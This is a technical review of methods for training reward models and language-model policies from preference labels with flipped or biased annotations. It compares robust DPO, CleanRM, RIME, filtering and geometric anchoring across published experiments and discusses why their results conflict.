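Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the learner knows the flip rate. In practice, they tune it by cross-validation, which means trying several rates and keeping the one that performs best on labels left out of training. Those labels contain flips too, so the winner depends on how the researchers measure performance. With plenty of labels on the 74% pair, the scores are:

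| Assumed flip rate | Fitted preference | Accuracy | Ordinary loss | Noise-aware loss | Robust DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 74% | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| 10% | 80% | 74% | 0.584 | 0.573 | 0.500 |
| 20% | 90% | 74% | 0.677 | 0.573 | 0.325 |

None of these four scores identifies the true noise rate of 20%. Accuracy can't distinguish the assumed rates because all three models predict A. The ordinary loss is lowest with no correction, since 74% is the best forecast of a noisy label. The noise-aware loss adds the assumed flips back, so all three models predict 74% and have the same loss. The robust DPO loss keeps falling as the assumed rate rises, so minimising it would give a rate that is too high.

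Tuning can still be useful on a real dataset. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the noise-aware loss can use the relations between pairs, as in the example with A, B and C. A setting may also score well because it prevents memorisation, in which case it is useful for training but doesn't estimate how often people err.

### When every pair has its own rate

A uniform flip rate is one unknown for the whole dataset, so evidence from one pair applies to all the others. When the noise depends on content, each pair has its own unknown flip rate. Suppose A is correct but plain, B is wrong but polished, and A wins 42% of the labels. This could mean that 42% of attentive people prefer A and no labels are flipped, or that 90% would prefer A after reading carefully but B's polish causes 60% of all labels on the pair to be flipped. Labels from a pair with an obvious answer can't distinguish these cases,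 because that pair may have a different flip rate.

Pan and colleagues therefore say that flip rates for individual examples generally cannot be identified from noisy feedback alone. Methods that estimate these rates have to add an assumption, for example that similar responses have similar flip rates. The flip model by Xu and colleagues assumes that features such as answer length predict the flips.

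Luo and colleagues give each pair a reliability weight equal to one minus its flip rate. Without further restriction, the weights could make almost any reward function fit the data by reversing every label that contradicted it. The method therefore penalises weights below 1, so that only labels that the model clearly contradicts get lower weights. This works if most labels are reliable and the model starts out roughly right, but the labels alone cannot establish either condition.

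They also prove a limit on finding individual errors. Suppose the learner already knows the true reward gap d, sees one label, and has no prior reason to think it more likely correct or reversed. The lowest possible error rate in deciding which it is equals

1 / (1 + e^|d|).

The chance that a label is flipped is 40% for a pair with a true preference of 60%, 10% for a 90% preference, and 1% for a 99% preference. Finding every flip in a large dataset requires each pair's preference to have log-odds of about the natural logarithm of the dataset's size. For 100,000 pairs, that is 11.5, or a preference of 99.999% on every pair. A learner might estimate the average flip rate well and still be unable to tell which labels are wrong.

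### How CleanRM uses a few clean ratings

CleanRM, the method by Pan and colleagues, estimates a separate noise rate for each example using a small clean set. It works on ratings of single responses, such as a like or a dislike, and models a good response x as receiving a bad rating with probability μ(x) and a bad response x as receiving a good rating with probability ν(x).

A neural network reads each response and estimates both rates. The method then converts the recorded rating r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into a recovered rating:

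(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

Suppose good responses are rated bad 10% of the time (μ) and bad responses are rated good 30% of the time (ν). The correction then replaces a good rating with 1.17 and a bad one with −0.5. Both values fall outside the range 0 to 1, but they average to the correct value for each kind of response. Good responses average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 1, and bad responses average 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.

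To train the network, CleanRM compares the recovered ratings with the clean ones by optimal transport, which measures the least effort needed to turn one collection of points into another. Matching a noisy example to a clean one takes more effort if their texts differ in meaning or their ratings differ. Training adjusts the network's noise rates to lower the total effort, so that recovered ratings come to resemble clean ratings of similar responses. CleanRM then trains a reward model on all the noisy ratings, using the two estimated rates in an unbiased loss like robust DPO's.

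SelectiveRM, an earlier reward model that Pan and colleagues also based on optimal transport, uses no clean labels. It matches the recorded ratings to the reward model's predictions and leaves out the worst matches. It is likely to leave out a low-rated response if the model predicts high ratings for similar responses. The developer must choose what share of the data to match. The best share is roughly one minus the noise rate, so the method still needs an estimate of that rate. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail when errors form a pattern as consistent as that of the correct ratings.

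To compare the two, they turned three datasets of ratings into good and bad labels and treated these as correct. They set aside 5% of the training data as the clean set and flipped some of the labels in the rest, using a separate reward model's predictions to vary the flip rate between responses. The table gives R², the share of variation in the ratings that the reward model explains, on clean test data. A score of zero means the model does no better than always predicting the average rating, and a negative score means it does worse.

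| Method | Uses clean ratings | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, an earlier method | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all | Yes | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating separate rates made a large difference, especially on HelpSteer. Clean ratings alone didn't guarantee a good result, since TrainRef barely beat SelectiveRM and several other methods with access to clean ratings did worse. When Pan and colleagues kept the separate rates but replaced the unbiased loss with a correction to the model's predictions, R² on HelpSteer fell to 0.232. Patrini and colleagues had found that correcting the predictions worked better than the unbiased loss in their image and text experiments.

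CleanRM's lead depends on the measure. SelectiveRM had a lower average absolute error than CleanRM on HelpSteer (0.119 against 0.163) and UltraFeedback (0.161 against 0.204), and a slightly higher one on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.112 against 0.105). R² gives large errors more weight than average absolute error does, so CleanRM may make fewer large errors but more small ones.

The improvement carried over to policies when Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a language model, against reward models fitted to the noisy PKU-SafeRLHF ratings. On HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, another language model judged 79% of the answers safe with CleanRM, 75% with TrainRef, 73% with SelectiveRM and 67% with no correction.

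A clean set of 5% still means auditing 5,000 ratings for a dataset of 100,000, which can be expensive. On UltraFeedback the benefit levelled off at about 60% of the full clean set, and at a 5% noise rate extra clean ratings hardly helped. The simulated noise may also have been unusually easy to learn, because it came from a reward model's predictions. Human errors may depend on things that don't appear in the text, such as tiredness.

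Even exact clean and noisy averages don't determine both error rates. Suppose half of a group of similar responses are good, but 60% receive good ratings. Annotators might accept all of the good responses and 20% of the bad ones, or they might reject 10% of the good and accept 30% of the bad. Pan and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true rates, but the proof assumes that every response has both good and bad clean examples among its close neighbours. The proof also uses the average recovered rating among responses with the same true label, which the learner can't calculate for the noisy data because the true labels are unknown.

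CleanRM doesn't yet apply to comparisons, the usual form of preference data. Pan and colleagues chose single ratings partly because products can collect likes and clicks without asking users to compare answers, and they leave comparisons to future work. A version for comparisons would have to estimate how an annotator's errors depend on both answers together. It would also need clean comparisons that cover the kinds of pair where those errors occur.

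### Errors that every source shares

Collecting labels from many sources doesn't remove an error that all the sources share. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyse a learner that, in each of K rounds, compares its behaviour with a fixed reference policy and receives a label from each of M sources. A source's probability of preferring the learner's behaviour may differ from the correct probability in each round, but these differences add up to at most ω per source over all rounds.

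They measure the learner's regret, the total shortfall in its chance of beating the reference policy compared with the best possible policy. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, no learner can guarantee regret below the larger of

√(K/M) and ω.

The square-root term comes from random noise and shrinks as sources are added. With 10,000 rounds, it is 100 for one source and 10 for a hundred. But if every source can be off by one percentage point per round, ω is 100 regardless of the number of sources, so going from one source to a hundred would improve the worst case only a little.

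Their proof uses two situations that produce identical labels. There are two actions. In one situation the first action beats the reference policy 51% of the time and the second 50%, and in the other the numbers are reversed. Every source answers at random in both. No amount of data can show the learner which situation it is in, so on average it chooses the worse action half the time. Over 10,000 rounds this costs

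10,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 50.

If the sources' biases point in different directions, they could partly cancel, and extra sources would help more than in this worst case. The biases won't cancel when sources follow the same misleading instructions or miss the same factual error.

A learner that ignores the bias can do much worse. Shi and colleagues show that a standard method which pools the labels and allows only for random noise can have regret proportional to ω√K, up to a maximum of K. Their own method gives less weight to rounds where its estimates are uncertain, which limits the regret added by the bias to a term proportional to ω. But someone has to supply an upper limit on the total bias, because the labels don't provide one, and the guarantee may fail if the true bias exceeds that limit.

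### Preferences, mistakes and behaviour

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made a more general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which describes how the person turns wants into actions, including any mistakes and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose.

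Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation that fits people's behaviour doesn't solve the problem of separating their goals from their biases. The same behaviour could come from people who are perfectly rational and want exactly what they do, people who want the opposite and always choose the worst action, or people who want nothing and follow fixed rules. Each of these explanations is about as simple as any explanation of that behaviour can be. A realistic account of human goals and biases is likely to be more complicated, so choosing the simplest explanation would tend to rule it out.

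The 74% preference is a small example of the same problem, with the reward gap as the goal and the flip rate as part of the planner. Assuming that flips are uniform, or that most people are right, rules out many combinations of goal and planner. Those assumptions can be sensible, and people make similar ones whenever they judge that a friend has made a mistake rather than changed their mind. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some such assumption has to come from outside the observed behaviour.

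Clean labels rely on an assumption of this kind too, because an expert's verdict is also behaviour, and someone has to decide to count it as correct. For example, the human labels for the pen-turning hand are mostly wrong if the programmer's formula defines the task, but they could all be right if the labellers' own idea of good pen-turning defines it.

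## What happens when the methods are tested against each other

Developers can rarely tell from the labels alone how noisy they are, so they have to rely on experiments to choose between correction, regularisation and filtering. In most published experiments, teams test their own method, usually on noise they added themselves. Which method performs best depends on the kind of noise, and sometimes on the task or the evaluation metric.

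### Uniform flips

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO, their unbiased loss, on film reviews. The task was for GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to continue the opening words of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1 and also supplied the preference labels. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and trained on 10,000 of them. They flipped 40% of the labels at random and gave robust DPO the exact flip rate.

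| Method | Score after 200 steps | Score after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO on clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SLiC, which stops widening a gap once it is large enough | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Plain DPO | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO (label smoothing) | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The spread of the scores suggests that nearly all were close to 0 or 1, so an average of 0.88 means about 12% of the reviews were negative. Robust DPO removed the damage completely. Smoothing made DPO worse, as expected when flipped labels have already softened the recorded preferences.

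The ranking changed when Chowdhury and colleagues trained a separate reward model and then used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train the policy. Correction still did best, at 0.94, but smoothing now helped, scoring 0.87 against 0.78 for the uncorrected version. This may be because PPO pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates, and a smoothed reward model gives fewer extreme scores to exploit.

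Robust DPO had other advantages in this test besides knowing the flip rate. Before the flips, the more positive review always won, so the true preference for it was 100% on every pair and no reward gap could be too large. This meant that the correction's main weakness, its tendency to push gaps towards infinity, did little harm. The score also measured only how positive a review was, so a model could drift away from natural writing without lowering its score. Plain DPO might have done better with more careful tuning. It scored 0.93 after 200 steps, fell to 0.72 after 400 and ended at 0.88, so stopping at 200 steps would have avoided nearly half of the loss in score.

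In their other test, Chowdhury and colleagues used Anthropic's dialogue data, whose flip rate is unknown. They tried rates from 10% to 40% and kept 10%, which gave the best accuracy on part of the test set. They then measured how much each method improved the starting model's win rate against annotators' chosen answers. With Llama 2 7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, the improvement was 51% for robust DPO, 46% for plain DPO and 39% for smoothing. The gaps were smaller for GPT-2 Large, which improved by 24%, 22% and 18% respectively. Smoothing used the 10% setting that had suited robust DPO, although raising that setting changes the two losses in opposite directions.

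In robotics, Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with a wider range of techniques at a 30% flip rate. They added each of four techniques to PEBBLE, the method that RIME builds on:

| Method | Walker (score) | Quadruped (score) | Button-press (success) | Hammer (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE alone | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
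| Truncated cross-entropy | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| Dropping high-loss labels | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

With two options, mean absolute error is the sigmoid loss multiplied by a constant, so its row shows how a symmetric loss performs. Mean absolute error helped a lot on Button-press but hardly at all on Walker. Truncated cross-entropy keeps only the first four terms of a series for the ordinary loss, so the loss on any one label can't exceed 2.1. Nishimori and colleagues report that their symmetric-loss method matched or beat existing robust methods at high noise rates in language-model tests.

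Label smoothing had almost no effect, but Cheng and colleagues used very little of it. They trained the reward model to give the recorded choice a probability of 95%. When 30% of a perfect scripted teacher's labels are flipped, a recorded label is right only 70% of the time, so 70% would be the best target for a network that memorises each label separately.

RIME's lead over simply dropping high-loss labels is also less certain than it looks. The runs varied so much that the 169-point gap on Walker is less than two standard errors, even if each average covers ten runs. Only RIME had a warm start, and without it, RIME's filter scored 457 on Walker and succeeded 65% of the time on Button-press, so simple dropping did better on both. On the other hand, the simple method could drop at most 30% of labels, a limit that happened to match the flip rate. The table is stronger evidence for selecting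 labels than for RIME's way of selecting them, and it includes no method that corrects the loss using a noise model.

Both teams injected noise that suited their own method. Robust DPO's formula assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped, and RIME's filter most easily detects random flips on clear comparisons.

### Three kinds of noise in language-model data

Gao and colleagues had no robust training method of their own to promote. They trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human labels and treated its scores as the truth. A language model with 770 million parameters then wrote eight answers to each prompt, which made four pairs. The prompts asked for summaries of Reddit posts or helpful replies in a dialogue. The researchers labelled the pairs from the true scores and added errors in one of three ways:

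- Random noise flipped every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise drew each label from the Bradley–Terry formula, with a temperature that set the error rate. Errors were most common on close calls.
- Gaussian noise added a random error to each answer's score before choosing the higher one, to imitate an inaccurate reward model.

They adjusted each type to produce the same overall error rates, from 5% to 50%, and trained the language model with DPO. They then measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer had a higher true score than the starting model's.

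When the error rate was below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time at 45% noise, but less than half at 50%. The steeper decline fits the rule that, under uniform flips, a label's value is proportional to (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. By that rule, raising the flip rate from 40% to 45% removes three-quarters of the label's remaining value.

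The three types of noise did similar damage at the same error rate. This seems to contradict Yu's lunar-lander result, in which errors on near-ties barely mattered and uniform errors did severe damage, but Gao and colleagues' stochastic noise affected many clear comparisons as well as close ones. They had many close pairs, and raising the overall error rate to 30% on the summaries required a temperature of 1.75. At that temperature, a pair with a reward gap of 2.20 still gets the wrong label 22% of the time.

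Gao and colleagues found that two common forms of regularisation did not help. A stronger KL penalty did not reduce the damage and sometimes added to it, including under random noise on the summaries. More dropout significantly lowered the win rate. They did not test smoothing, IPO, symmetric losses or early stopping.

Filtering worked much better against stochastic and Gaussian noise. The filter calculated a Bradley–Terry confidence from the two answers' scores and dropped pairs below a threshold. At a threshold of 80%, it removed more than half the data but still improved the win rate on both tasks at every noise rate. A threshold of 99% removed too much data and made the results worse. Against random noise, filtering did not help at any threshold.

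The scores came from the same reward model that defined the correct answers, which a practitioner doesn't have. Even so, the filtering made little use of this advantage. Gao and colleagues say that a threshold of 50% removed nothing. If the filter had compared the scores with the recorded labels, every wrong label would have had a confidence below 50% and been removed. The filter must instead have dropped pairs with similar scores, whichever answer the label favoured.

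The results depend on the type of noise because dropping close pairs lowers the rate of stochastic and Gaussian errors, which are most common on those pairs, but not the rate of random flips, which are equally common on every pair. The experiment shows that removing close pairs can be worth the lost data when someone can identify them accurately. It provides little evidence about filters such as RIME or Yeh and Li's committee of reward models, which instead check whether a label contradicts a prediction.

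### Errors that depend on the clips

A filter that flags labels contradicting the reward model's predictions should work less well when errors fall on pairs where the model has no firm prediction. In January 2026, Li and colleagues tested RIME against several kinds of content-dependent noise on Walker, Quadruped and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A scripted teacher labelled the clips, and the researchers flipped 10% to 40% of its labels.

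They also trained agents with three methods that don't account for noise: PEBBLE, and RUNE and SURF, which build on PEBBLE to need fewer labels. RUNE rewards the agent for exploring where the reward is uncertain, and SURF also trains the reward model on labels the model itself predicts. The table shows average returns over five runs on HalfCheetah at a 30% flip rate.

| Noise | Labels most likely to flip | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE |
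|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any | 473 | 466 | 456 |
| Magnitude | Clips that differ in how hard the joints push | 440 | 307 | 370 |
| Distance | Clips with similar movements | 381 | 399 | 437 |
| Encoded distance | Clips that a neural network represents similarly | 369 | 490 | 566 |
| Uncertainty | Clips with similar predicted rewards | 182 | 322 | 413 |
| Magnitude hybrid | A mixture of magnitude and uncertainty | 403 | 356 | 413 |
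| Distance hybrid | A mixture of distance and uncertainty | 295 | 514 | 353 |
| Encoded-distance hybrid | A mixture of encoded distance and uncertainty | 433 | 440 | 404 |

RIME outperformed the other methods only under uniform and magnitude noise. Li and colleagues suggest that magnitude noise is easy to detect because the wrong labels share a visible feature. At a 40% flip rate, distance-hybrid noise reduced RIME's return to 0.04, while PEBBLE still scored 280. SURF usually did worst, perhaps because it trains on its own predictions and so multiplies any errors in them.

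RIME's threshold helps explain why it struggles with uncertainty noise. If the reward model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, RIME's thresholds on Walker and Button-press would accept either label. Uncertainty noise is also more harmful than ordinary mistakes on near-ties. It flips the labels on the pairs the model is least certain about, and early in training these can include clips of very different quality that the model can't yet tell apart.

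Li and colleagues report that RIME was not consistently the best method in 94% of HalfCheetah settings, 63% of Walker settings and 56% of Quadruped settings. RIME compares better on the final returns they publish. Across eight types of noise, including uniform noise, and four flip rates, another method had a higher final return than RIME in 26 of 32 settings on HalfCheetah (81%), 16 of 32 on Walker (50%) and 9 of 32 on Quadruped (28%). The percentages they report may be larger because they reflect whole learning curves rather than final results.

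RIME can also easily lose a comparison with the best of three rivals. Against PEBBLE alone, RIME had the higher final return in 54 of the 84 settings with content-dependent noise. It won 24 of 28 on Quadruped and 20 of 28 on Walker, but only 10 of 28 on HalfCheetah. Cheng and colleagues had already found no advantage on HalfCheetah under uniform flips, where RIME averaged 602 and PEBBLE 605 across five flip rates. Part of the reversal therefore comes from a task where RIME had no advantage to begin with, although uncertainty and distance-hybrid noise clearly made its results there worse.

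The two studies' results also conflict under uniform noise. At a 30% flip rate, their results on Quadruped are close, with Cheng and colleagues reporting 301 for RIME and 125 for PEBBLE, and Li and colleagues reporting 313 and 130. On Walker, Cheng and colleagues report 741 for RIME and 431 for PEBBLE, while Li and colleagues report 363 and 535. The two RIME results on Walker differ by about four standard errors, which is too much to attribute to chance. The type of noise was the same, so a difference in the training set-up probably changed which method won.

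Content-dependent noise wasn't always harder for RIME than uniform noise. Across the three tasks, it led to lower returns in 20 of 24 cases at a 10% flip rate but only 11 of 24 at 20%. These cases include adversarial noise, which uses the true labels to choose flips that RIME is likely to miss. On Walker, adversarial noise did less damage than uniform flips at every rate. On Button-press, RIME's return varied widely with the type of noise even at the same flip rate. With 40% of labels flipped, it was 68 under uncertainty noise, 1,238 under uniform flips and 2,907 under magnitude noise.

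The test with one type of noise, the magnitude hybrid, may also have been unfair to RIME. Li and colleagues tried several mixtures and chose a separate "optimum" for each task and flip rate, which probably means the mixture that did the most damage.

### A teacher that was wrong 46% of the time

Li and colleagues also replaced the scripted teacher with vision-language models. They used three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL to compare images from CartPole, a task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. They discarded comparisons that the model labelled as uncertain or as showing no difference. In the table, returns closer to zero are better.

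| Teacher's size | Labels wrong | Return with the teacher's labels | Return with uniform flips at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |

The smallest model was wrong almost as often as a coin toss, yet the agent learned most of the task from its labels. The model mostly erred on pairs of pictures in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle, so the agent could still learn from the clear comparisons. Training failed when labels were flipped at random at the same rate, regardless of how close the comparison was. Under the (1 − 2ε)² rule, about 140 labels with this uniform noise would be needed to match one clean label.

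At low error rates, the result reversed, and the 32-billion-parameter model's labels led to a much worse return than flipping 7% of labels uniformly at random. Its few errors may have followed a pattern that the reward model could learn, but the difference could also be due to chance, because the larger models had only one run each.

The smallest model's success did not carry over to a harder task, in which a robot arm had to push a football into a goal. The smallest model got 46% of those labels wrong and the largest 30%, and no agent learned to score reliably, whether its labels came from a vision-language model or from uniform flips. Some errors came from similar pictures, as in CartPole, but others came from failing to detect the ball, which can reverse even a very clear comparison. In one example, the model's output described the ball as out of view when it was already in the goal.

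### Flips that favour short answers

Cho and colleagues found a similar reversal in language models in February 2026. They trained Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion parameters) on Anthropic's dialogue data and flipped labels either at random or by a length rule that made shorter answers look better. They compared plain DPO, Dr. DPO and their own geometric anchoring, which gives unstable pairs less weight without modelling the noise. The table shows how often each trained model ranked a test pair correctly.

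| Labels flipped | Plain DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | Geometric anchoring, random flips | Plain DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | Geometric anchoring, flips by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
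| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Under random label flips, geometric anchoring was never more than one percentage point ahead of Dr. DPO. Its lead over plain DPO was 3.5 points without added noise and 2.8 points at a 40% flip rate, so its advantage had little to do with the added flips.

The methods performed differently when label flips depended on response length. From a 20% flip rate upwards, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO and slightly worse than guessing. Its design may explain this, because it gives more influence to labels that the model already fits. "Prefer the shorter answer" is an easy rule to learn, and once the model has learned it, Dr. DPO gives more influence to the labels that follow it. Geometric anchoring did better than plain DPO until the flip rate reached 40%, where the two tied.

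The way each method calculates rewards could explain some of that resilience. Geometric anchoring uses the reward from SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no starting model for comparison and divides an answer's log-probability by its length. DPO and Dr. DPO don't divide by length. Cho and colleagues left SimPO out of this test, so it's unclear whether the anchoring or the length adjustment protected the model. Plain DPO's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 54.3% when the flip rate went from 10% to 20%, which suggests that differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

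Geometric anchoring was weak at identifying wrong labels. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, 30% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels, compared with 17% in the highest-weighted fifth. Most of the pairs it gave the lowest weights were therefore labelled correctly.

### Why the results conflict

The type of noise explains many of the disagreements, but not all. Some methods also receive information that a practitioner wouldn't have. Robust DPO had the exact flip rate in the film-review test, and Gao and colleagues' filter had the true scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends robust DPO when the developer knows the flip rate and IPO otherwise. Its reason for choosing IPO is that a squared loss bounds the influence of wrong labels, but this is doubtful because a squared loss gives a label more influence the more it contradicts the model.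 IPO also finished last in the film-review test, though at a much higher flip rate than the 15% in the guide's example.

Methods with the same name can also differ. The formula for robust DPO in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) has a plus sign where Chowdhury and colleagues have a minus sign, and omits the division by 1 − 2ε. That formula is label smoothing, which scored 0.83 in the film-review test, while robust DPO scored 0.99. Anyone who used it as a baseline would be reporting label smoothing's performance as robust DPO's. Cho and colleagues also describe robust DPO as label smoothing, and the "R-DPO" in their main results is an unrelated method that corrects for answer length. The two methods are also easy to confuse in TRL, a library for training language models, where the setting for robust DPO's flip rate is called "label_smoothing".

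The number of labels can matter as much as the method. Cheng and colleagues gave every method more labels when the flip rate was high. At a 30% flip rate, they used twice the basic number on Walker, Quadruped and Button-press, and four times as many on Hammer. With only the basic number, RIME's results at that flip rate were much lower:

| Task | RIME with the basic number of labels | RIME with the larger number |
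|---|---|---|
| Walker | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 117 | 301 |
| Button-press | 39% | 80% |
| Hammer | 2% | 59% |

On Quadruped, PEBBLE scored 125 with 4,000 labels, and RIME did slightly worse with 2,000. A developer with a fixed label budget might therefore gain little from a filter that looks impressive in the main comparison.

Methods that protect against noise can also perform worse than plain DPO when the labels are good. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested this by training Llama 3 8B to turn health workers' instructions about priorities into reward functions. Without added noise, plain DPO scored 55.0, Dr. DPO 40.0 and DPO-PRO, the paper's own robust method, 35.3. At a low noise setting, the order reversed, with plain DPO scoring 45.0, Dr. DPO 54.8 and DPO-PRO 63.9. Both robust methods scored higher with noise than without it, which worse labels can't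 easily explain, so the rankings at each noise level are more informative than the changes between levels.

In other tests, the robust methods did better even without added noise. In the dialogue experiment by Cho and colleagues, Dr. DPO beat plain DPO by almost three points before they flipped any labels, perhaps because the original labels were already noisy. RIME scored 959 on Walker with perfect labels, compared with 877 for PEBBLE, although RIME's warm start may explain the gain.

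No experiment compares all the main approaches under the same conditions. *PLC-DPO* (2026) lists several newer methods for language models, including ROPO, which combines a noise-aware loss with repeated filtering, and γ-PO, which sets a different target margin for each pair. The comparisons above omit both, as well as RE-PO, which estimates annotators' reliability. Im and Li have a theory of how ordinary preference losses behave under noise but leave the comparison with noise-robust losses to future work.

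The choice of score can change the ranking. Cho and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 20% of the labels flipped at random and compared its answers with those of a reference model. Geometric anchoring had the highest raw win rate at 29.9%, followed by SimPO at 24.6% and Dr. DPO at 23.3%. After an adjustment for answer length, Dr. DPO rose to second place with 27.4%, behind geometric anchoring's 27.8%. In training runs without added noise, geometric anchoring's adjusted win rate varied by more than this 0.4-point gap.

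Many language-model tests measure how well the trained model ranks pairs of answers, while robotics tests usually measure what the agent does. Chowdhury and colleagues found that accuracy on clean pairs and policy quality rose and fell together in their experiments. But a policy can be good despite low accuracy if the errors fall mainly on unimportant comparisons. The smallest CartPole teacher, for instance, labelled only 54% of pairs correctly, yet its agent learned most of the task.
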